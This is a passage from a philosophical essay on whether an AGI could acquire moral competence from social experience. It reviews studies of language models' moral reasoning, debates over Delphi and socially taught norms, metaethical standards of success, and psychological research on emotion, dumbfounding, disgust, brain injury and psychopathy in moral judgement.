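The comparison with people needs care, however. Kilov and colleagues used each model's first answer but selected the best human answer to each scenario, usually from several, which favoured the humans. The second experiment also used new human respondents. Because every score is relative to the human answers, better human answers would lower all the models' scores even if the models did just as well as before. Style may have influenced the judges too. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than the public on any task, which could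 mean that moral skill is widespread or that the judges couldn't recognise expertise.

These models are also old by the standards of late 2026. In the more recent test of moral sensitivity, irrelevant noise had little effect on the moral content of what eight models noticed, which suggests that the weakness may not be general. Neither study tested what a model would notice unprompted over a month in a working shop.

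Hardly anyone has run a test like that. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 66 of them, the models faced a fixed set of cases, and by the survey's assessment only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered. Kilov and Lazar also worked on the experiments with the 12 scenarios, so although the counts are striking in themselves, the survey and the experiments both reflect one group's view of what is missing.

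### When there is no agreed answer

Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority opinion of paid volunteers. This works for clear cases, but for the sick cat, 60% of people might excuse Ruth and 40% might not. If testers used the majority's answer as the key, a system that always sided with the majority would score perfectly, even though nobody had shown that the other 40% were mistaken.

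Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. It should give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy in one respect, because a machine doesn't have to find the single right answer to a question that divides thoughtful people. It is also more demanding, because the reasons have to be good and have to be the ones that produced the verdict. About half of the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the stated reasons had actually produced them.

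MoReBench, a test that Scale AI described in January 2026, scores a model's reasoning and allows for several defensible conclusions. It contains 1,000 scenarios (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, *MoReBench*, 2026). For each one, experts in moral philosophy wrote 20 to 49 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, weighted from −3 to +3. Another language model checks the tested model's written reasoning against each criterion and adds up the weights.

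Models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes, but fewer than half of those about logical process, such as weighing competing considerations. One scenario concerns an AI chess tutor whose students rely on it too much. If it helps them less, they may learn more but do badly in an important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned that the tutor might be hindering real learning, then described a system that would improve learning for everyone. GPT-5-mini stated the conflict and suggested adapting the amount of help. Both answers were harmless, but only GPT-5-mini's addressed the conflict.

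Handoko and colleagues also found almost no correlation between models' scores on MoReBench and on tests of mathematics and programming, and the largest models did not consistently beat medium-sized ones. These results count against the view that moral competence comes with general intelligence. If moral reasoning were simply intelligence applied to moral questions, models that were better at mathematics should usually have been better at moral reasoning too.

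The weak correlation has other possible explanations. The test scores what a model writes down, but a larger model may weigh considerations without writing out every step, and some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. The model that did the scoring was also imperfect, with an F1 score of about 76% (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed criteria and false matches). And a correlation can be weak among models that are all fairly capable, even if capability matters a great deal over a wider range. The result counts against a simple link between mathematical skill and visible moral reasoning in the models of 2025, but it doesn't show that moral reasoning needs something other than intelligence.

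Good judgement about an unclear case sometimes means waiting for more information. Ruth can't decide about the ex-husband's claim to the bike until she knows who bought it, so she should ask both of them for a receipt. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Kilov and colleagues tested this and found that Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers were better than the human answers at naming what else they would want to know, even in the experiment where the model was worse at finding the relevant facts. But listing useful questions when asked is easier than stopping to ask them, unprompted, before handing over the bike.

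## Whether the norms a society teaches are the right ones to learn

Ruth was lucky that her colleagues taught her good norms. Colleagues in another shop might have taught her to charge foreigners double, and a quick newcomer would have learned that as easily as the rules about promises. An AGI that learned moral norms from the people around it would also depend on those people having good ones.

### Three things "socially constructed" can mean

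People who think a machine could learn morality sometimes add that moral rules are socially constructed. They may mean any of these claims:

- People learn their moral beliefs from other people.
- Moral norms exist only because people uphold them.
- Whatever a society upholds is morally right.

We can't tell whether moral beliefs are true from the fact that people learn them from each other. People also learn arithmetic from each other, and seven times eight would still be 56 even if every teacher taught 54.

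A moral norm is a rule that people hold each other to, so it is nearly true by definition that norms exist only because people uphold them. If everyone stopped minding about missed dates, Ruth's shop would no longer have a norm against missing them. But it might still be wrong to let customers down. Anyone who rules that out has to claim that whatever a society upholds is right. On that view, a reformer who condemns an accepted practice is mistaken until she persuades enough people.

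The argument about AGI depends only on the claim that people learn norms from each other's words, examples and reactions. If they do, an AGI has something to learn from, whether or not the norms are good. The further claim that a society teaches the right norms would guarantee that a good learner ends up with the right norms, but few people would accept that guarantee once they saw which norms it covers.

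### A perfect learner in a slave society

Suppose an AGI learned its norms in a slaveholding American town in 1840. It would learn that returning a runaway slave is honest, like returning a stray horse, and that hiding him is theft. It would learn which punishments the neighbours thought excessive, and it could apply these norms to new cases. If researchers compared its verdicts with those of the free townspeople, it might score 100%.

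This AGI would have learned a community's moral norms, so the example doesn't refute the claim that an AGI could learn them. But it would lack moral competence, because it would reach its verdicts without considering what slavery does to the enslaved. *Morality first?* (Sharadin 2024) makes a similar point about training on human ratings, which produces a system that people can teach to hold any moral view they choose. Sharadin contrasts a machine that can weigh objects with one that can come to hold any view about their weight.

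One reply is that societies also teach people how to object. Even in the slaveholding town, children learned to complain about unfairness, and adults asked them how they would like it if someone did the same to them. Enslaved people were part of the society too, and many of them condemned slavery. An AGI that learned from everyone would therefore learn the case against slavery as well as the practice.

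But an AGI would have to know what the objectors thought. Several slave states outlawed teaching enslaved people to read or write, so an AGI trained on written records would learn mostly their owners' views. It would also have to do more than count objections. A system could predict exactly what an abolitionist would say and still side with the abolitionist's neighbours because there were more of them.

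A learner could instead test the norms against each other and against the reasons people give for them. The townspeople presumably also taught that one shouldn't take a child from its mother or keep a man's wages. Slavery breaks both rules unless enslaved people are an exception, and the learner can ask why they should be. If people answer that enslaved people can't look after themselves, the learner can check that claim and find it false.

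This works better than counting opinions, but consistency alone doesn't favour abolition. A slaveholder can make his norms consistent by deciding that the rules about children and wages protect only free people. He can also stop making factual excuses and say that enslaved people's suffering matters less than his own, and then no evidence about how much they suffer will change his mind. A Kantian would say he is still reasoning badly, while a follower of Hume might say he lacks sympathy.

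Some people raised in slave societies came to reject slavery, so such an upbringing doesn't make criticism impossible. But some clever and well-read people defended it, often while profiting from it. An AGI might be a fairer judge because it would have nothing to gain from slavery, unless its developers had trained it to serve someone who did.

### From what people think to what is right

Modern societies also have norms that a learner shouldn't copy. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Zeerak Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe hold. They object to Delphi partly because a model trained on people's moral verdicts could inherit such views.

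Delphi's developers reply in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that their work was descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, while "abandoning babies is bad" is a prescriptive one. But Delphi's answers were prescriptive in form. Told about someone with a soy allergy drinking soy milk, it answered "It's bad", though this isn't a moral matter. Talat and colleagues also point out that a description of moral opinion should include the disagreements, whereas a system that gives one verdict has to leave them out. In Delphi's case, three crowdworkers assessed a verdict for each example, and the majority's view counted as the correct answer.

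The critics compare this with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was very close to the real weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check and morality has nothing comparable. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that hold whatever people think, might not accept that reasoning but should still distrust the average. Averaging works for the ox because some people guess too high and others too low. If someone had told everyone beforehand that the ox was 200 pounds lighter than it was, the average would probably have been about 200 pounds too low. Slaveholders' opinions about slavery were wrong in the same direction, so including more of them in an average wouldn't have corrected the error.

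Delphi's developers could have avoided part of the criticism by having it report that, say, 72% of their annotators would disapprove of an action. That would only describe the annotators' opinions, and a reader could disagree with the 72%. A description wouldn't be enough for an AGI that acts, because somebody has to decide whether it should do what the 72% want. The developers had already begun to make such decisions. They describe their aims as primarily descriptive, but they allow for counteracting predicted social bias, and calling an opinion a bias usually means that people shouldn't act on it.

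Talat and colleagues also worry about accountability. If Delphi gives a bad verdict, the crowdworkers don't know about it and the model can't answer for it, so there is nobody to argue with. They would rather have people make moral decisions and have engineers build in safety directly, as a seat belt protects a passenger without understanding ethics. This is good advice for many products, but it helps less with an AGI that handles bookings, complaints and refunds all day, because its designers can't foresee every case in which someone might get hurt.

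### Giving the learner something fixed

A learner might do better if some of its values didn't depend on what it was taught. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) starts from the idea of epistemic luck, which here means having a true moral belief only because one happened to learn from good examples. A model that labels hitting people as wrong is lucky in this sense if different training would have led it to label it as acceptable just as readily.

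Olson proposes giving machines a few very general moral axioms, such as that human beings have worth and that one shouldn't harm others. The machine would adopt a norm only if it could justify it from these axioms. It would treat other moral opinions as facts about what people think. In the slaveholding town, it would record that most free people want runaways returned and could use this to predict their behavior, but it would not return the runaway.

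Olson also suggests a way to test for luck, based on the questions that psychologists ask children about hitting and pyjamas. Researchers would first train a model on correct judgements, then on the same judgements reversed, such as "you should hit others with a bat". They would also add false exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. A good model would change its judgements about conventions but keep its moral judgements, and would have to trace the moral judgements back to the axioms. Olson reports no results from such a test.

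The first part of the test rewards a model for keeping whichever moral judgements it learned first. If slaveholders had written the "correct" set, a model that kept returning runaway slaves would have passed. The requirement to justify judgements from axioms is meant to prevent this, but "don't harm others" doesn't specify what counts as harm or who counts as "others". Olson leaves much of this to experience of the world. Olson also raises the objection that the axioms may rest only on the say-so of the people who encode them, and answers that very abstract axioms depend less on any one society. That seems right, but a more abstract axiom is also easier for a slaveholder to accept and interpret in his own favour.

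In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) doubts that moral norms have fixed foundations. She thinks people like to anchor changing norms in something that seems permanent, such as a constitution or a holy book, and compares this to putting up tall buildings on a swamp. People who do this see the end of legal slavery as the correction of a mistake about principles that were there all along. She thinks it more accurate to say that a society and its ethics evolve together. Her account may explain how norms change, but anyone who thinks abolition was an improvement still needs a standard for judging it.

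Bryson asks whether AI systems should count as moral agents or as beings to whom we owe something. She argues that because societies construct their ethics, people have to choose the answer and can't discover it by studying machines. People also choose which machines to build, and she recommends that they avoid building any to which they would have obligations, and that they hold the makers responsible for what machines do.

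Bryson's argument shows that an AGI could learn from social experience how people treat colleagues, customers and dogs, but couldn't learn its own proper place from a society that hadn't decided on one. She wants that decision to be coherent and to disturb existing norms as little as possible. Disturbing norms as little as possible may be sensible for robots, but in 1840 it would have been an argument for keeping slavery.

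Sharadin objects to a different feature of many training methods. Developers try to teach machines moral values before, or instead of, other values such as humour, politeness and prudence, an approach he calls Morality First. He thinks this would make sense if three assumptions were true: that moral values are more important than others, that methods for teaching them would also work for other values, and that values mostly interact by outweighing each other. He doubts all three. For example, moral values don't always outweigh others, because an act that is very slightly disrespectful but enormously improves your life may be the right choice.

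One value can also strengthen or weaken another. Sharadin suggests that a joke may get funnier when you learn that its target is a terrible person, and less funny when the target is someone everybody loves. If values are connected in this way, a machine that studied only moral values would get a distorted picture even of those. Sharadin doesn't claim to have proved that values are connected, but he says that many philosophers take the view seriously and that developers take a risk by ignoring it.

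His criticism fits Delphi better than today's language models, which are trained on jokes, recipes and business advice long before they are trained on moral ratings. It also gives some support to learning from social life. Ruth learned when a joke about a customer was cruel while learning what the others found funny.

### What would count as success

Philosophers who disagree about what moral truth is will also disagree about whether the AGI in the slaveholding town has failed. Lu (2026) reviews several of the main positions in *Meta-ethics and AI* and focuses mostly on whether AI systems could have an ethics of their own. The same positions also imply different standards for learning norms from people.

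A moral realist would say the AGI has learned the town's opinions but got the moral facts wrong. On this view, people's opinions are at best evidence of the facts, and a successful learner would correct them, for instance by looking at who is harmed. Lu reports a warning from the philosophers Michał Klincewicz and Lily Frank that a machine built to detect moral facts could mistake a bias for a fact, because nobody has a reliable way to detect moral facts. Such a mistake could be worse if the machine were confident in it, because a machine that is sure of its view on slavery has less reason to listen to enslaved people.

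Constructivists, whom Lu does not discuss by name, think that moral truths are the principles people would accept if they reasoned together under fair conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. People who might turn out to be slaves would be unlikely to choose slavery, so the AGI has failed here too. To succeed, it would have to treat the town's norms as provisional and work out which of them people would choose under those conditions. An AGI might be good at this, since it could consider many more positions than a person can, but someone would have to decide which conditions count as fair.

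Relativists think moral truth varies between societies, so a simple relativist would have to say that the AGI succeeded. Of these positions, only simple relativism needs the claim that whatever a society upholds is right. A simple relativist would also have trouble saying which society they mean, because the slaveholders and the people they enslaved lived in the same town and upheld different norms. Lu makes the related criticism that relativism can explain why moral views differ but offers no way to settle conflicts between them.

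Error theorists think that moral statements presuppose objective moral facts and that no such facts exist. If they are right, no human or machine could learn moral truths about slavery or anything else. A learner could still succeed in the sense of learning a useful practice, such as one that helps people cooperate. Lu points out that a machine built on this view might aim at a substitute, such as a low score on an index of harm, and have no principled way to detect when the index was misleading. For example, if the index left out enslaved people, the machine could count the town as a success.

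Developers don't have to settle this dispute before they build anything, because realists and constructivists would both want a machine that learns people's norms and stays open to reasons for revising them. Lu sets a high standard for this kind of reflection, requiring a system to find the inconsistencies in its own moral framework and revise the framework. A system that changes its answers because people reward some and punish others doesn't meet that standard.

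### Whose norms an AGI should learn

An AGI used worldwide would serve communities that disagree about moral norms. Suppose a chain of repair shops asks 1,000 people whether a mechanic may accept cash from a grateful customer. Of these, 900 live in a large country where 80% say no, and 100 live in a small country where only 10% say no. Overall, 73% say no. A system that followed this majority would tell mechanics in the small country to refuse the money, although 90% of the people asked there think accepting it is fine.

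The chain could have its system learn each country's norms separately. This works well for cash gifts. People in both countries may agree that mechanics shouldn't take bribes or insult customers, and differ only about what a gift means. An AGI could then learn the shared norms along with the local facts. But if most people in one town think the shop should turn away Roma customers, a system that learned local norms would turn them away. The Roma customers live in the town too, so calling this "the community's norm" takes the majority's side.

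Lu uses "pluralism" to mean the view that several values hold everywhere but sometimes conflict, and that people have to balance them in particular situations. A pluralist AGI would let communities balance these values differently, within limits. It could accept either country's rule about gifts, since both rules give some weight to honesty and gratitude. It would reject slavery, which gives almost no weight to the freedom or welfare of the enslaved, and it would serve the Roma customers.

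Lu says that most current language models describe their views as pluralist when asked, but attributes this to their training and not to reflection. Lu also warns that there may be no common scale for comparing values such as dignity and welfare, and that a system that can't rank them may hesitate when it has to act quickly, or compromise where it shouldn't. If the shopkeeper wants no Roma customers and the Roma customers want ordinary service, serving them only on Tuesdays would be a compromise, but it would still be wrong.

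Somebody must also decide which values are on the list and how far a community may go in balancing them. Sharadin argues that developers can't stay neutral, because representing every value accurately would not settle how a machine should trade them off. He wants developers to make these choices openly or pass them on to users. Users could reasonably choose how blunt a system is or how much it jokes. But if the shopkeeper can choose how much weight his Roma customers' interests get, he will choose very little, so developers would have to set some limits. A few companies would then be setting moral limits for people worldwide, most of whom had no part in the decision. This makes Talat and colleagues' demand that people be able to contest such norms more pressing, because a customer who is turned away needs to reach someone who can change the rule.

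## What studies of people show about emotion in moral judgement

Even if an AGI learned a community's norms, and the norms were good, a sentimentalist might doubt that it could judge by them without feeling anything. Premise 4 is meant to answer this doubt: what makes humans good at moral judgement is intelligence and not emotion. Psychologists have tested ideas close to this for decades, but someone who says that morality depends on emotion may mean any of four things:

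- Emotion accompanies moral judgement. Ruth feels annoyed when she judges that the mechanic let a customer down.
- Emotion causes moral judgement. She judges him as she does because she is annoyed, and would have been milder if she had felt nothing.
- People need emotion to develop the capacity for moral judgement. Ruth could judge the mechanic coldly today, but only because she had feelings as a child.
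- People need emotion to act on their judgements. Without feeling, Ruth would know that she ought to cover her colleague's shift and stay in bed.

A defender of premise 4 can accept that emotion accompanies moral judgement, because it may do so without causing the judgement. The premise is hard to defend if emotion causes most moral judgements, or if nobody could learn to make them without it. If people need emotion only to act on their judgements, premise 4 could still be true of moral competence, but an agent with competence alone might not act on its judgements.

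### Verdicts without reasons

Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential moral psychologist of the 1960s and 1970s, thought that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning. He asked people, for example, whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and studied the reasons they gave. Haidt (2001) proposed a different account, the social intuitionist model, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. He argued that a quick intuition usually causes the judgement, and that reasoning follows when somebody asks for a justification. The person then looks for arguments that support the judgement, as a lawyer would, instead of weighing both sides. Haidt allows that private reflection sometimes changes a person's mind, but he thinks that what other people say does so more often.

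Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are students travelling together. They decide to sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and two colleagues read this to 31 American students, and an interviewer then argued against every reason the students gave for condemning it. At the start 20% thought the act was all right, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they just knew it was wrong, a reaction Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

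Even if Haidt is right, the intuition need not be an emotion. He classes moral intuition as a kind of cognition, and a chess player can see at a glance that a move is bad without feeling anything about it. But he thinks emotion is often involved, and describes a flash of revulsion at the thought of incest. He also cites interviews in Brazil and the United States about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's answers about whether it would bother them to watch the act predicted their verdicts better than their answers about whether anyone was harmed.

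Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons but that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the pair would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

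Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Most dropped reasons they had given earlier, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These responses made them look dumbfounded, but when the researchers asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of those who had withdrawn their reasons said they had felt pressed to or had thought the interview's rules required it.

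In a third study, 53 students answered surveys over several weeks. Only 14 believed both that Julie and Mark had caused no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed, so only these 14 lacked a reason to disapprove. Four of them disapproved anyway. In interviews, one withdrew her disapproval, one withdrew her general principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

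The same students also rated their disgust. The odds of disapproving were about 19 times as high among students who thought the relationship would suffer as among those who didn't, while each extra point on a five-point disgust scale roughly doubled the odds. When Royzman and colleagues put both into one analysis, only the belief about the relationship still clearly predicted the verdict. The comparison is slightly biased against disgust, because the students rated it about six weeks after giving their verdicts but reported their beliefs about harm after four weeks. Royzman and colleagues also accept that a person who already thinks an act is wrong may look for harm in it.

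McHugh, McGann and colleagues examine this last problem in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. Agreeing with a reason somebody offers you doesn't show that you judged for that reason. If Ruth turns down a concert because she is tired, and then hears that the band has cancelled, she may say "Well, exactly!", but the cancellation didn't affect her decision. McHugh and colleagues gave the story to 110 people online. When they excluded everyone who agreed with a suitable principle, as Royzman's team had, 14 people remained and none were dumbfounded. When they excluded only those who had also mentioned the principle unprompted, 52 remained, and eight of them said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason.

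Other answers also suggest that the looser test excluded too many people. Of the 22 participants who said there was nothing wrong with the act, 12 had agreed with a principle or a prediction of harm that should have led them to condemn it. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but uncommon. The eight dumbfounded participants were 7% of the sample, and 62% of participants offered a reason. Distraction may increase dumbfounding. The lecture page *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a report from Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund that occupying people's working memory made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts, as we would expect if the verdicts didn't depend on effortful reasoning at the time.

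Quick moral judgements might still depend on reasoning that people did earlier. Fine's reply, *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, argues that past reflection can become automatic and that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic verdict. Similarly, an experienced mechanic can recognise a worn bearing by its sound because he once learned about bearings. The dumbfounding research is only indirect evidence about whether emotion causes judgement. It shows that people often judge before they can say why, but it doesn't show whether the quick process is a feeling, a stored conclusion or fast thinking.

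### Bad smells and bitter drinks

Psychologists can test more directly whether emotion causes moral verdicts by producing the emotion and seeing whether the verdicts change. They have mostly used disgust, which a rotting smell can cause even when nobody has done anything wrong. Anger usually arises because someone seems to have done wrong, so an angry person may already have made a moral judgement.

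*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes the early experiments. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, "take" or "often". They then judged misdeeds more harshly if the description contained their word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged more harshly when the room smelled of "fart spray". They also reported that people who pay close attention to their bodies became harsher at a filthy desk, after writing about a disgusting experience, or after watching a man search a revolting toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and the philosopher Jesse Prinz reported that a bitter drink also made people harsher.

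Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, with about 5,100 participants, on whether people judge an act more harshly when they feel disgust unrelated to it. Their review included 19 unpublished tests of the effect. On average, disgust raised condemnation by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen participant from a comparison group about 53% of the time.

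Even this small effect may not be real. It averaged 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. The less precise published experiments also tended to report bigger effects, as would happen if small experiments with weak results had gone unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin estimated the missing results and corrected for them, the average fell to −0.01. Even if the true effect were 0.11, an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The bitter-drink experiment had 57 people in total, split into three groups.

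Many of the experiments also produced other reactions as well as disgust. Viewers may disapprove of the man in the film because he is a drug addict looking for his drugs, and someone made to sit at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit on the effect of disgust.

Studies that induced disgust with tastes or smells had found larger effects than studies that used other methods, which made the bitter-drink experiment a good one to repeat. Several laboratories did so together in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi and colleagues, 2020). They gave each participant a bitter, neutral or sweet drink and asked for moral verdicts on six stories. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a register of replications, records a failure to replicate, with every confidence interval including zero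 and some effects opposite to the prediction. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two further studies, with 1,412 people in total, in which disgust did not make verdicts harsher, even among the people most sensitive to their bodily states.

People who are easily disgusted in general tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so disgust sensitivity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in moral judgement. But the disgust may not cause the harsher judgements. Landy and Goodwin point out that we often encounter disgusting things because someone has broken a norm, for instance by not cleaning up after a dog. A person who is strict about such norms may notice more of these things and so feel more disgust. Conservative politics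 could also contribute to both disgust sensitivity and harsher judgement.

There is better evidence that judging something wrong produces disgust. People report feeling disgusted by some misdeeds, though in everyday speech "disgusted" often means "angry". After reading about such a misdeed, they are also more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". Researchers have also seen the facial expression of disgust in people who received an unfair offer in a money game, though some psychologists think the expression signals disapproval rather than nausea. So emotion quite often accompanies moral judgement.

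These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that any stray unpleasant feeling makes our moral judgements harsher. They provide much less evidence about feelings that the case itself arouses. Ruth could discount a bad taste in her mouth and still rely on the anger she feels on the customer's behalf.

A 2011 study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman compared the influence of people's feelings about a case with that of their beliefs about it. Participants judged dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. According to Landy and Goodwin, their verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do the least harm than on whether they felt more disgust than sympathy. This supports premise 4, though people may care about doing the least harm because of a feeling.

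### Scans and injuries

In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about dilemmas like the two about the runaway trolley. Up-close harms produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion. Greene argues that people will divert the trolley but won't push the man because two processes compete. In his account, the thought of pushing someone with your own hands sets off a quick emotional response against it, while slower, more deliberate thinking adds up the lives saved.

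A scan can show that this activity accompanies a judgement, but not that it causes one, so Greene and colleagues also measured how long people took to answer. In 2001 they reported that people who approved of an up-close harm took longer than those who disapproved, as if they had to overcome a feeling first. When other researchers reanalysed the data, they found that the difference came largely from a few cases that almost everyone rejects quickly, such as killing an unpleasant boss. A later experiment gave a more reliable result. A distracting task slowed verdicts in favour of sacrificing one person, but not verdicts against it. However, the distraction didn't make people approve less often, so the experiment is only modest evidence that the two processes compete to determine the answer.

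Brain injuries provide a stronger test, because researchers can see whether judgement changes when part of the brain is damaged. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that people seem to need for emotions such as guilt and compassion. These patients were more willing than others to approve of directly harming one person to save several. Their answers were similar to other people's on dilemmas without direct personal harm, and on direct harms where most people agree quickly.

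If the injury affected patients' verdicts by weakening their emotions, this is the best evidence so far that emotion causes some moral judgements. It is also evidence that people can make many moral judgements with much less emotion. But weakened emotion may not be the right explanation. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with such damage were more likely than others to reject unfair offers of money, which makes them seem more irritable rather than less emotional. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues reported that patients with damage in the same area were unusually lenient towards people who tried to harm someone and failed. These patients might have trouble responding emotionally to a bad intention, or trouble weighing an intention properly against an outcome. The second seems at least partly a problem with thinking.

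The age at injury seems to matter a great deal. People injured as adults can often still say what someone ought to do, even when they have become reckless and unreliable themselves. That fits the view that people need emotion to act on their judgements. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas the way much younger children do. Perhaps they never had the feelings from which other children learn, which would mean people need emotion to develop moral judgement. But there were only two of them, and such an early injury also makes it hard to plan or to learn from punishment, so a child might miss out on moral learning for several reasons.

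All of this research assumes that we can tell which parts of the brain deal with emotion, but many neuroscientists doubt that emotion has its own parts of the brain. The amygdala, which popular accounts describe as the seat of fear, also helps direct attention to whatever matters at the moment. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is active when people compare the value of ordinary things, such as two snacks. So activity in one of these areas doesn't prove that someone is feeling an emotion, and damage there doesn't simply remove emotion and leave intelligence intact.

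This overlap is a problem for both sides. A sentimentalist can't point to a brain area and call it the emotional one, and a defender of premise 4 can't assume that intelligence would work normally without emotion. But two processes can share parts without being the same, so it still makes sense to ask which one caused a particular failure of moral judgement.

### Psychopathy

Haidt notes that Hume's idea of a person with full powers of reason and no moral feeling sounds like a psychopath. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, shallow emotions, deceitfulness and impulsive behaviour. If psychopathic people judged as well as everyone else, that would suggest moral judgement doesn't need much emotion. If they couldn't tell right from wrong, that would suggest people need emotion to learn the difference.

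In 1995 James Blair gave 20 men in British secure hospitals the questions used to test whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Ten of the men were psychopathic, and they largely failed to make the distinction that the other ten made. They were also less likely to explain that an act was wrong because it hurt someone. Blair thinks children normally find other people's distress unpleasant and so learn to recoil from acts that cause it. On his account, a child who doesn't mind the distress would learn the rule against hitting as a convention, like a rule against wearing pyjamas to nursery.

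Oddly, however, the psychopathic men erred by saying that breaking conventions would be wrong even if an authority allowed it, not by saying that a teacher could permit hitting. Blair suggested that they might have been trying to show how well they had learned the rules, since they hoped to be released. If so, we can learn little from their answers about whether they understood the distinction.

In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong, so that calling everything wrong would no longer help. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified the wrong acts, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled research on psychopathy and moral judgement and found a reliable but small link, which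 suggests that psychopathic people's moral judgements are, on the whole, fairly similar to other people's.

So the research on psychopathy gives little support to the claim that people need normal emotions to make normal moral judgements. The worse behaviour of psychopathic people also can't show by itself that people need emotion to act on what they know. Researchers diagnose psychopathy partly by looking for lies, broken commitments and crimes, so people with the diagnosis will tend to behave badly whether or not missing emotions are the cause.

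Railton adds that psychopathic people have serious difficulties with attention, with controlling impulses and with picturing bad consequences, including consequences for themselves. These difficulties may partly explain their trouble keeping to plans and relationships. Many also get angry easily, so they don't lack all emotion. Because their intelligence doesn't work perfectly and they still have some emotions, neither side can use them as a clean test of premise 4.

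Sentimentalists can also reply that prisoners who pick the right acts from a list may only know what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can say which acts are sins. If a moral judgement is partly made of feeling, these prisoners are only reporting other people's judgements. No questionnaire can rule this out. But a sentimentalist who gives this reply can no longer count Blair's result as evidence, because on this view psychopathic people would fail to make moral judgements whatever answers they gave.

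### Autism and empathy

In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathic people with autistic people. She drew on accounts by and about autistic people who found it hard to work out what others were thinking or feeling, but who cared a great deal about treating them properly. Some had made explicit rules for situations that other people handle by instinct. Psychopathic people may read others well enough to manipulate them, but lack this concern for treating them properly. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to find out what there is reason to do and to do it, a view closer to Kant's than to Hume's. If she is right, someone can develop moral judgement, and act on it, with much less empathy than sentimentalists thought necessary.

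Autistic people differ from each other as much as other people do, and this doesn't show that they lack feeling. Much of the research describes difficulty with cognitive empathy, and many autistic people report that once they know someone is upset, they feel it strongly, sometimes overwhelmingly. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, may partly explain why some studies find less shared feeling. It is more common among autistic people, but many don't have it. Non-autistic people are also often bad at reading autistic people, as the autistic sociologist Damian Milton points out, yet nobody concludes from this that non-autistic people can't be moral.

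These facts weaken Kennett's argument, because the autistic people she describes may have intact affective empathy. On that reading, psychopathic people understand others but don't care what happens to them, autistic people care but sometimes have to work harder to understand, and moral competence depends on caring. Victoria McGeer also objects to Kennett's argument. She suggests that the people Kennett describes are moved by other strong feelings, such as a passion for order and for things being as they should be. If unfairness distresses them, they aren't reasoning without emotion.

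Kennett's examples still support a narrower claim, that people can become morally competent without quickly sensing what others feel. Suppose Ruth's new colleague never notices from a customer's voice that the customer is upset. He can still ask, "Did you need the bike for something this weekend?" and treat the answer as a reason to stay late. The examples don't show that he could do this if he had no feelings at all.

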